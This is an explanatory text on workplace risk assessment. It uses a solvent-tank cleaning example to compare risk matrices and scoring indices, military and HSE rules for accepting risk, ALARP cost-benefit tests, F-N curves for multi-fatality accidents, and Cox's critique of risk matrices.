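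A two-factor matrix can show that improvement only as a lower likelihood of death, and only if the change is large enough to move the hazard to a lower level. The form does not rate exposure separately, so the team must include the weekly entries in its occurrence score.

### What each level requires

Manuele insists that managers attach an action to each level, and offers this set as a basis for discussion.

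| Level | Action |
|---|---|
| High | Operation not permitted |
| Serious | Corrective action has high priority |
| Medium | Corrective action in appropriate time |
| Low | Risk acceptable; further action optional |

With the military matrix, the manager would have to make the blades a priority. With the machine-tool matrix, the job could go on as it is with the same blades, if the manager gave "Low" the same meaning. Where an organisation should draw these lines is a separate question from how it computes the level, and he expects the lines to differ in other matrices.

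Some methods are also stricter than others. Manuele prohibits work rated "High", whereas for scores over 400, Kinney and Wiruth advise managers only to consider stopping work until they have made at least interim corrections.

### Who may accept the risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, the risk level determines who must approve the risk. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so the matrix doesn't rule out any level of risk. But an official of the right rank must accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard.

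The department's instructions on buying equipment specify the ranks. The January 2015 version of one of them, Instruction 5000.02, assigned them as follows.

| Level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive, the senior procurement official of a military department or agency |
| Serious | Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium and Low | Program manager |

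The current text of the standard is Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as active. The 2012 text named instruction 5000.02, but Change 1 refers to the 5000 series in general, so a programme has to check which instruction now applies to it.

Before an official can accept a Serious or High risk, the Department of Defense requires formal concurrence from a "user representative" of equivalent rank. For a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The rule means that a program manager alone cannot overrule those who bear the risk.

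Local rules differ on who can approve High risks. In an instruction, the Navy (2007) reserved that approval for an Assistant Secretary. At AEDC, an Air Force test complex in Tennessee, the commander approves High risks without consulting anyone outside the complex, then notifies two higher safety offices within five working days. The complex reviews these risks every year and whenever the system changes. It also relabels the standard's "Serious" level as "Medium", so the mixing tank would be a Medium risk there with the same ratings.

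If the plant copied the military system, the manager could not approve the tank job alone. A Serious risk would go to someone more senior, and a person of similar rank who represented the technicians would have to agree. This makes it harder to accept a bad risk quietly, and it leaves a record of who accepted it. But it doesn't cap the risk, because an official who is senior enough may accept any level.

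### Scoring the tank again

A high score is supposed to lead to changes and then to a new score. In the company process that Manuele reproduces, if the residual risk is still unacceptable, the team repeats the process to find further controls. MIL-STD-882E has a similar loop, in which "initial risk" is the fixed starting point and "target risk" is the level the program manager plans to reach.

In *Risk*, Eaton and Little write that the choice at this stage is to avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept the risk. Insurance, one form of transfer, would protect the plant's finances but leave the technician no safer. For the tank, the manager therefore has to avoid or mitigate the risk, and works through the controls in Z10's order.

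Spray nozzles would eliminate the need for entry, but suppose the manager decides that the plant can't afford them this year. A water-based cleaning product would deal with the vapour but not the blades. The next option is an engineering control, a disconnect switch beside the hatch that cuts power only to this agitator. The technician can lock it off without walking to another floor or choosing from a row of identical switches.

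Suppose the switch reduces the wrong-motor mistake from twice a year to once in ten years. Fatal starts fall from one in 10,000 entries to one in 200,000, and the chance of a death over 2,000 entries falls from 18% to just under 1%. Severity doesn't change, since the blades would still kill anyone they caught. The next table lowers the relevant rating by one step in each numerical method, and also applies MIL-STD-882C's numerical limits to the military matrix.

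| Method | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Military matrix, word scale | Remote: Serious | Improbable: Medium |
| Military matrix, numerical limits | Frequent: High | Occasional: High |
| Machine-tool matrix | Remote: Low | Remote: Low |
| 5 × 5 matrix | 5 × 2 = 10, high | 5 × 1 = 5, moderate |
| Fine | 25 × 2 × 0.5 = 25 | 25 × 1 × 0.5 = 12.5 |
| Kinney and Wiruth | 1 × 3 × 15 = 45 | 0.5 × 3 × 15 = 22.5 |
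| Risk priority number | 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 | 10 × 1 × 7 = 70 |

The assumed risk has fallen by 95%, but every numerical score has only halved, because one step on these scales can represent a large change in probability. A manager who took half the score to mean half the risk would greatly undervalue the switch. The machine-tool matrix would show no benefit from installing it.

On the military matrix, the result depends on how the plant defines likelihood. The word scale lowers the job to Medium, so it may continue while the plant plans further improvements, but the numerical limits keep it at High. Under those limits, the chance of a fatal start would have to be below one in 2 million per entry to reach Serious, and below one in 2 billion to reach Medium. No plant could show a chance that low from its own records, so the manager would have good reason to reconsider the nozzles.

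The Department of Defense advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment where the outcome could be catastrophic or critical. Skipping the switch and relying on training and a permit would go against that advice. The department's standard also requires programmes to verify that each measure is installed and works, so the manager would have to test the tank's switch before entering a lower score.

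Manuele adds that the follow-up should check whether the controls create new hazards. An ordinary electrical switch beside an open hatch could spark and ignite the solvent vapour. The plant would need a switch designed for flammable atmospheres, and the team would have to rescore the fire hazard with that switch in place.

Eaton and Little call acceptability a moving target, because people judge a risk differently as they learn more about it. A score also stops applying when the job changes, for example if the ventilation fan begins to fail more often or the plant starts cleaning the tank every day.

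### Putting a price on the improvement

Both naval reports go on to ask whether a correction is worth its cost. Fine divides the risk score by two more numbers:

justification = risk score ÷ (cost factor × degree of correction)

The cost factor rises from 0.5 for work under $25 to 10 for work over $50,000. Despite its name, the degree of correction is lower for more effective measures, ranging from 1 for a measure that eliminates the hazard to 6 for one with only a slight effect. A result above 10 justifies the expense, though he calls that figure arbitrary and invites others to change it.

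For the explosives ovens, he considered a $5,000 barricade to protect people walking past. The barricade scored 25 ÷ (3 × 2), or about 4.2, so he rejected it. He proposed portable barriers and warning signs instead, and thought extra fail-safe devices on the ovens would be better still. In another case, employees sometimes put flammable solvents in household refrigerators that could produce sparks. He accepted warning stickers for 100 refrigerators, which cost $87 and scored exactly 10. He expected the stickers and better supervision to reduce the risk score from 30 to 10.

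Kinney and Wiruth use a similar calculation, with a divisor based on the cube root of the cost. Moving their propane tank away from the road would cut the risk by 75% and cost $30,000, which gave a score of 3.3. A guard rail would cut the risk by 50% and cost $400, which gave a score of 9.3. They preferred the guard rail and suggested considering a speed limit too.

Such formulas can work against the ranked order of controls, because stickers and speed limits cost less than redesign. The tank's disconnect switch, with a risk score of 25 and a degree of correction of 2, would pass Fine's test only if it cost $100 or less in 1971 dollars. Fine makes an exception for highly hazardous situations, in which the organisation should act whatever the formula gives. He also says that a hazard still matters after a measure is rejected, and that the organisation should look for a cheaper measure.

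### Judgements that look like measurements

Manuele's caution about assessments that only look quantitative also applies to his 5 × 5 matrix, whose numbers he calls qualitative. The caution matters for the tank, whose score of 22.5 depends on choosing "conceivable but very unlikely" over "only remotely possible". The decimal comes from the multiplication, and it makes the score look like a measurement even though it reflects no knowledge of the agitator.

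Kinney and Wiruth concede that they chose their index's values arbitrarily, but argue that the values are consistent with one another and so give a realistic *relative* score. Fine goes further and calls a single score from his index "meaningless" until there are others to compare it with. On this view, an index only has to put hazards in a sensible order, which it can do as long as the same people apply the same standards to all of them. The textbook *Advanced Safety Management* reprints Fine's report as an addendum.

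The answer is good when the task is to set priorities. On the laboratory's list, men working in an unsupported ditch in soft soil score 750. Even if the tank's score of 25 were wrong by a factor of ten, the ditch would still rank above it.

But both reports use the scores for more than ranking. A job that scores above Fine's upper line has to stop, and the justification formula divides the score by a cost, which makes sense only if a score of 50 represents about twice the risk of a score of 25. According to the foreword of Fine's report, the formulas saved "many thousands of dollars" within months because projects that the risks did not justify were cancelled. Kinney and Wiruth say that their bands rest on experience and are very conservative, but they publish no accident data to support them. The manager can use either index to decide whether to fix the ditch or the tank first, but not to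 establish that a score of 25 or 45 is low enough for the technician to climb in.

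## How the limit of acceptable risk is set

A limit of acceptable risk is, for example, the highest risk of death that a technician may run to clean a tank. Regulators and engineers have based such limits on four grounds: the risks people already run, the cost of reducing the risk further, each person's right to protection, and the level of safety achieved in the past. Most real limits combine two or more of these.

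### Risks people already run

A regulator can limit the risk a new activity adds to a small fraction of the yearly risk of dying that people already face. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this in its 1986 policy statement on safety goals. For people living near a reactor, accidents at the reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that Americans generally face, and operating the reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. According to NRC (1998), the Commission told its staff in 1990 to use these goals to define "how safe is safe enough".

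The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, made a similar comparison in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reasons that an extra risk of one in a million is extremely small compared with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

Adding 0.1% to a person's existing risk makes little difference to them, and people can picture the increase because they already have some sense of how dangerous ordinary life is. But people who drive have usually chosen to travel and benefit from the trip, whereas people living near a reactor may not have chosen its risk and may gain little from it. People also put up with some risks only because they have no alternative. Small additions also accumulate, so a thousand activities that each added 0.1% would together double the original risk.

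### Cost against benefit

Money spent on reducing one hazard can't be spent on another. If one measure prevents a death for £10 million and another prevents a death for £2 million, spending £10 million on the first prevents one death, while spending it on the second would prevent five. For this reason, the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends common values for preventing deaths and other harms, so that departments would do more where protection is cheap and less where the benefits don't justify the cost.

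HSE's main objection to weighing costs against benefits is that this method sets no upper limit on risk. If a risk is expensive enough to reduce, the calculation can leave a worker facing almost any chance of death. HSE also notes that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits. The totals can also hide who benefits and who bears the risk. For example, a plant that decides against a safety measure saves money while its technicians remain at risk.

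### A right to protection

On this view, every person is entitled to some minimum level of protection, however much others would gain by withholding it. Regulators usually express this as a maximum risk that no individual may exceed. This is attractive because it stops an organisation from putting a few people in serious danger to benefit many. For example, a cheaper product for thousands of customers does not reduce the risk to a technician who faces a 1 in 200 chance of death each year.

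HSE's practical objection to such limits is that assessors who must show that nobody's risk exceeds the limit tend to assume the worst case. They then overestimate the risk, which alarms the public or forces companies to pay for precautions out of proportion to the danger. There is also a difficulty in principle, because a right to protection doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. It must permit some, since a right never to be put at any risk would forbid driving past someone's house. Whoever chooses the amount usually resorts to comparisons or costs.

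### What past practice achieved

A regulator can also require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. The best-known limit in aviation, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, came about this way, according to European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

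A limit of this kind is known to be achievable, and a company can sometimes apply it without estimating any probabilities. In *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, describes the rules for significant changes to the main line. A company may show that a hazard is acceptable by following codes of practice, by comparing the new system with a similar existing one, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

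But the record may be bad. The Space Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, about one in 68, and few people would accept that rate as the target for a new spacecraft. Copying the best available practice can also be unreasonably expensive, as in HSE's example of a furniture maker who has to keep the workshop as clean as a medicine factory. HSE also acknowledges that there may be no good practice to copy for a new hazard.

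### HSE's three bands

HSE combined these grounds in a framework it calls the "tolerability of risk". It took the upper limits from its earlier work on nuclear power stations and suggested the following figures for the risk of death.

| Band | Annual risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
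| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The right to protection matters most in the top band of the table, where no benefit normally justifies the risk. Cost matters most in the two lower bands, and good practice applies in all three. The word "tolerable" is meant to convey reluctance. It describes risks that people will put up with for benefits such as jobs or electricity, as long as someone keeps the risks under control.

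On the figures assumed earlier, the mixing tank has a 1 in 200 chance of killing its technician each year. That is five times HSE's limit for a worker, although the same job was "low" risk in the machine-tool matrix. The new disconnect switch reduces the chance to 1 in 4,000 a year, which is in the tolerable band.

The plant could also get below the limit, without making the tank any safer, by sharing the work among six technicians, who would each face a risk of 1 in 1,200 a year. HSE's assessors usually calculate the risk to a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it, partly so that an employer can't make a job look safe by replacing the people who do it.

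The upper limits are lenient. A worker who faced a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. In 1999/2000 the actual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). HSE says the limits "rarely bite", partly because it chose them with the activities that are hardest to control in mind, and partly because a risk that high tends to provoke public objections first.

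HSE describes the figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and it allows exceptions, for example when emergency crews are saving lives. It hasn't withdrawn the figures, and when it updated the document's web page in July 2024, it still presented the text as its decision-making process. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that companies also use the document widely.

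### What "reasonably practicable" requires

Even when a risk is below the upper limit and in the tolerable band, the employer must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

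Employers usually start with established good practice, and most never need a calculation. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, HSE expects the guard to be in place however briefly people use the machine. The plant could not justify leaving it off on the grounds that the technician spends only 25 hours a year in the tank. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* does not let employers use a calculation to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective.

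For measures that go beyond good practice, the employer can compare costs and benefits in money:

most the employer should spend = deaths prevented × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor

The *value of preventing a fatality* was about £1 million in 2001. HSE explains that this means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that anyone's life is worth £1 million. The figure is the sum of 100,000 such payments. HSE doubled it for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. ORR gives the 2024 value for railways as £2,467,000, and the *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* from RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, mention a further revision in 2025–26.

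The *disproportion factor* weights the comparison in favour of safety. According to ORR, no court has set a figure, but in its submission to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested a rule of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high risks to the public.

HSE's checklist gives an example, using 2003 values. A chemical plant will run for another 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. Each benefit below is the number of people multiplied by the value per person, the yearly chance of an explosion and the 25 years.

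| Harm | People | Value per person | Benefit of preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company should be ready to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the explosion. The sum is small for an accident that would kill 20 people because the chance of an explosion over 25 years is only 1 in 4,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, which the company could never confirm from its own records. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the company should be ready to spend ten times as much. HSE asks companies to test how much their conclusion changes with such inputs, and warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or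 more.

### The cost test on the tank

The disconnect switch clearly passes the same test. It would lower the chance of a death from 0.005 to 0.00025 a year, which prevents 0.095 deaths over 20 years. At the 2024 rail value, that is worth about £234,000. Applying a factor of 3 justifies spending up to about £700,000, far more than any switch costs.

The spray nozzles are harder to judge because their value depends on whether the plant fits the switch first. Suppose they cost £100,000. For the tank as it is today, they would prevent 0.1 deaths over 20 years, and the plant should be willing to pay up to £740,000. Once the switch is in place, they would prevent only 0.005 deaths, and the limit falls to about £37,000. A plant that fits the cheaper switch first can then reject the nozzles as grossly disproportionate, even though they are the better measure. HSE's rules allow this because the normal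 starting point is the present situation in the workplace. The manager would still have to add the benefit of removing the solvent vapour, since HSE wants every reduction in risk counted, not only the one that prompted the measure.

The manager described earlier put off the nozzles because the plant couldn't afford them this year. HSE does not accept that reason and excludes an employer's ability to pay from the calculation, because otherwise workers at a struggling firm would get less protection than those at a rich one.

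Rail companies apply the test similarly. ORR found that Transport for London and ScotRail both use a factor of 3. The metro operator Nexus judged it grossly disproportionate to re-engineer its escalators, where accidents are frequent but mostly minor, and paid for a campaign to educate passengers. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, has used its new costing tool to assess three recommendations from accident investigators. The company rejected changes to existing train protection equipment after a collision at Salisbury, and accepted better management of trackside vegetation after a derailment and a collision with a fallen tree.

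### Numerical limits in other industries

HSE's figures apply to a person over a year. Other regulators count in flight hours, launches, missions or working lives.

| Limit | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| NRC safety goal, accidental death | 0.1% of background, or about 1 in 2 million | Risk of early death for an average nearby resident, per year |
| NRC safety goal, cancer | 0.1% of background, or about 1 in 500,000 | Risk of fatal cancer for people in the area, per year |
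| Catastrophic aircraft failure | About 1 in 1 billion | Each failure condition, per flight hour |
| US launch rules, public as a whole | 0.0001 | Expected casualties per launch |
| US launch rules, one member of the public | 1 in 1 million | Chance of becoming a casualty, per launch |
| NASA, commercial crew capsules | 1 in 270 | Loss of the crew, per 210-day mission to the space station |
| US Supreme Court, benzene case | 1 in 1,000 | Example of a "significant" risk of death; regulators apply it to a working life |

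Under the US launch rules in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may begin a flight only if all risks to the public meet the criteria. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 450.101-1*, defines collective risk as the expected number of casualties and individual risk as one person's probability of becoming a casualty. PolicyRisk gives the collective limit as one in 10,000 per launch for people not involved in it. Because the limit applies to each launch separately, the public's total risk grows with the number of launches. An operator that launched 100 times a year, always exactly at the limit, would expect one casualty a century.

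The NRC's goals, by contrast, guide the regulator, and individual reactors do not have to meet them. The goals are also annual averages. In 1998, NRC staff suggested that a separate goal might be appropriate for temporary reactor states, such as some shutdown operations, when the risk can be much higher for a short time. The tank has the same problem, since an annual average does not show that the technician runs the whole risk in 25 hours. The staff also pointed out that the Chernobyl accident had shown environmental damage to be a major effect on society, but neither goal counts contaminated land.

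Unlike the other figures, the benzene figure of 1 in 1,000 is a level of risk that justifies regulation, not one that workers must accept. It comes from a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on benzene in workplace air because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not first shown that the existing risk was significant. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the justices, said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well think a one in a thousand chance of dying from inhaling petrol vapour was. He added that the requirement to show significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has used 1 in 1,000 as a guide ever since.

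OSHA measures the 1 in 1,000 risk over a 45-year working life, which is about 1 in 45,000 a year. HSE's upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 4.4% over the same 45 years. HSE's limit is therefore about 45 times as high as OSHA's figure, though the two look identical without their time periods.

Some limits don't include a probability. For the solvent vapour, HSE in 2001 would have used a maximum concentration in the air, because scientists seldom know enough to convert years of breathing a substance into a probability of illness. HSE called dose a "necessary surrogate for risk". There were two kinds of limit. Where scientists could identify a level with minimal risk, and employers could meet it, that level became the limit. Otherwise, as with many substances that cause cancer or asthma, the limit reflected what was reasonably practicable in the activity where exposure was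 hardest to control, and employers had to keep exposure as far below it as they reasonably could.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't reflect whether a plant's accidents would kill one neighbour at a time or all of them together. Suppose 1,000 people live nearby and each faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of being killed each year. That could mean an accident that kills one person about once a century on average, or one that kills all 1,000 about once every 100,000 years.

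Engineers plot accident risk on an *F–N curve*, which shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N *or more* people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require a plant's curve to stay below it.

HSE fixed one point on such a limit by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to a cluster of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the sites were improved, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the resulting limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other accidents, such as a burst dam or a stadium crush.

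To cover accidents of other sizes, someone has to choose how steeply the limit falls. Both axes are normally logarithmic, so F × N stays constant along a straight line with a slope of −1, and F × N² stays constant along one with a slope of −2. The two lines, drawn through HSE's point, give these limits.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
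|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. At a site exactly on that line, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people would cause an expected 0.023 deaths a year or so, and accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 would cause the same number. A slope of −2 requires the deadlier accident to be a hundred times as rare. Expected deaths are then about 0.09 a year in the smaller range and 0.009 in the larger one, so the limit allows far fewer expected deaths from the larger accidents than from the smaller ones.

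Supporters of the steeper slope argue that a disaster does more harm than the same number of separate deaths because it can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and shake trust in the authorities. The Netherlands adopted a slope of −2 in its guideline for chemical sites, which sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people and 1 in 10 million a year for those that kill 100 or more. At 100 deaths, the Dutch guideline is a thousand times stricter than a line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point. Critics reply that a person loses just as much by dying alone as by dying with a thousand others, and that a regulator who concentrates on disasters may neglect the small accidents that kill more people in total.

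Even with the gentler slope, the limit can accept the more dangerous of two sites and reject the safer one. Suppose site A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and happens once in 9,000 years. This breaks the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, although the site's expected toll is about 0.011 deaths a year. Site B has three possible accidents: one that kills 10 people once in 1,200 years, one that kills 100 once in 12,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 once in 120,000 years. It meets the limit at every number of deaths, yet its expected toll is 0.025 deaths a year, more than twice that of site A.

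The limit also depends on what counts as one site. A company that could treat its factory as two sites would get two allowances, so HSE counts all the chemical units that one company controls in one location as a single activity. Neither line has a natural end, which raises the separate question of whether a regulator could extend one as far as human extinction.

### Workers, neighbours and volunteers

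HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. The US launch rules make the same distinction, with an individual limit of 1 in 100,000 per launch for staff at neighbouring launch facilities and 1 in a million for everyone else. The usual justification is that workers consent to the risk, since they know something about the job, are paid and trained for it, and can leave. People living near a plant get little from it, may not know what it stores, and can escape the risk only by moving house.

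Consent explains the limit for astronauts even better, because they are volunteers who understand the danger unusually well. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a space station mission, about 3,700 times the risk that a launch may impose on a bystander.

The technician's consent is weaker. People who need the wages may not feel free to refuse, and few would know that the yearly risk is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 20,000. The plant manager could tell the technician the figure and offer extra pay, but HSE's upper limit would still apply. The limit protects workers from bargains they might accept only because they have no better offer.

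Rules aren't always looser for risks that people take voluntarily. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay with a commercial activity centre. HSE's parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, noted in its consultation that the past risk of death in such activities was low and that governments normally reserve licensing for much more hazardous work, such as making explosives. The public wanted licensing anyway, and it came into force in 1996. According to HSE, this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures.

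The limit is also stricter for new houses than for existing ones. When a developer proposes houses near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most projects where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. The general limit for the public is 100 in a million a year, so people already living near the plant may have to tolerate ten times the risk at which HSE would usually advise against new houses. HSE's reason is that refusing permission is cheap compared with making an existing site safer.

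### Who has the right to decide

The people exposed have the strongest claim to set the limit, because they are the ones who may die. But if every neighbour had a veto, one refusal could close a plant that supplied a whole region, and a resident could hold out for a large payment. Majority voting would prevent this, but a large town could then vote to put the danger on the few streets beside the site.

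The company that profits from a risk usually makes the first decision about whether it is acceptable. Under British law, the company that creates the risk judges whether a precaution is reasonably practicable, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) does not routinely check these judgements. The company knows its equipment better than any inspector does, but it also saves money each time it concludes that a measure costs too much. The law therefore requires it to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and the courts make the final decision. Self-interest can also promote safety. ORR found that train operators often act to protect their reputations and are more willing to pay for measures against accidents that could kill many people.

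The state can speak for everyone, including people who don't know that they are at risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, concluded that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", but that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could express a view. HSE says that this recommendation led to its document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations. For chemicals in workplace air, HSE split the decision between two groups, both of which included employers, employees and scientific experts. The first group looked for a level with minimal risk. If there wasn't one, the second weighed the health risk against the cost of control.

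However, governments have their own interest in hazardous plants, which provide fuel, jobs and tax revenue. At Canvey Island, ministers decided how much risk residents should tolerate. HSE then used that decision as a benchmark for major sites elsewhere, although the people living near those sites had no part in the decision.

A company can also make one group safer by moving the danger to another. The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk. The neighbours are safer because a single leak releases less, but the workers who change the drums face a new risk. HSE requires the company to subtract that added risk from the benefit, to the extent that the company controls the risk.

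## Where risk matrices rank hazards wrongly

A limit on acceptable risk protects people only if the assessment puts each hazard on the correct side of it. A risk matrix can fail to do this even when assessors agree on every score and their estimates are accurate, because it sorts likelihood and severity into a few categories and discards the differences within each one. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox compared matrix ratings with *quantitative risk*, defined as likelihood multiplied by severity, and found that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

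### A reversal with accurate estimates

Suppose the plant manager compares two hazards that would damage equipment but hurt nobody. Likelihood is the chance of the damage within a year, and severity is the cost of the damage as a fraction of £1 million. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 in five equal categories, so values up to 0.2 rank 1, values from 0.2 to 0.4 rank 2, and so on up to 5. The manager multiplies each hazard's two ranks, as in Manuele's 5 × 5 matrix.

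| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.21 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.124, or £124,000 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.152, or £152,000 |

The manager would deal with A first, even though B costs the plant about 23% more in an average year. B would do nearly twice as much damage as A, but both rank 2 for severity, so the score doesn't reflect that difference. A is only about one and a half times as likely as B, but it falls in a higher category and so ranks higher for likelihood.

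The errors can be larger at the low end of the scales. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.01 scores 5 × 1 = 5. A hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.19 each scores 1 × 1 = 1, even though its expected loss is four times as large.

Published matrices can produce reversals too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses the MIL-STD-882C matrix. A system that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour has a "frequent" but "negligible" hazard, so its risk is Medium. A system that spills 10 pounds once a week arguably also has a "frequent" hazard, but the severity is "marginal" or worse, so its risk is High. Yet the Medium-risk system spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the High-risk one.

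The ratings in this example are clearly in the wrong order only if the harm depends on the total amount of fuel spilled and not on how it escapes. An engineer might reasonably worry more about 10 pounds in one pool, which could catch fire.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox set out conditions that a matrix must meet to avoid the worst of these errors. They apply to a matrix with red cells for the highest risks, green cells for the lowest and at least one colour in between.

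*Weak consistency* means that every hazard in a red cell has a higher quantitative risk than every hazard in a green cell. It does not constrain the risks of hazards in cells of intermediate colours.

*Betweenness* means that a slight increase in likelihood and severity can't turn a green hazard red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. The MIL-STD-882C matrix fails this condition. A critical hazard at the top of the "improbable" range is Low, but if it became slightly more likely and just severe enough to count as catastrophic, it would be High. In the 2012 edition's matrix, no Low cell touches a High cell, even at a corner.

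*Consistent colouring* means equal risks get the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green. A cell is green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as high as those in any red cell. The rule for red cells is the reverse, and all other cells get an intermediate colour.

### Why the conditions leave so little choice

The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the proof, which starts from a line joining all hazards of equal risk. On the plant's matrix, a risk of 0.12 could be a likelihood of 0.6 with a severity of 0.2, or a likelihood of 0.3 with a severity of 0.4. For risk to stay the same, likelihood has to fall as severity rises, so the line slopes downwards across the grid. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the line can't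 follow them and has to cut through the cells.

A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose A's cell were red and B's were green. They meet where likelihood is 0.4, and the line for a risk of 0.12 crosses the middle of that edge, so both cells contain hazards with risks above and below 0.12. B, in the green cell, has a risk of 0.152, but a hazard in the red cell with a likelihood of 0.41 and a severity of 0.21 has a risk of only 0.086. A green hazard would then have a higher risk than a red one, which breaks weak consistency. The same argument works for any two cells that share an edge.

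A red cell also can't be in the row for the lowest likelihood or the column for the lowest severity. Those categories go down to zero, so every cell in them includes some tiny risks. If the cell for the greatest severity and the lowest likelihood were red, it would include a hazard with a severity of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.01, whose risk is 0.009. Some hazards in the green cell in the bottom corner have a higher risk, 0.036.

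Consistent colouring then makes every cell in the lowest row and lowest column green, because these cells contain risks as small as those in the green corner and none as high as those in red cells. The next row and column can't contain red, because a red cell there would touch a green one. With three colours and equal categories, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids each have only one colouring that meets all the conditions. A 5 × 5 grid has two, and Krisper reprints this one.

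| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

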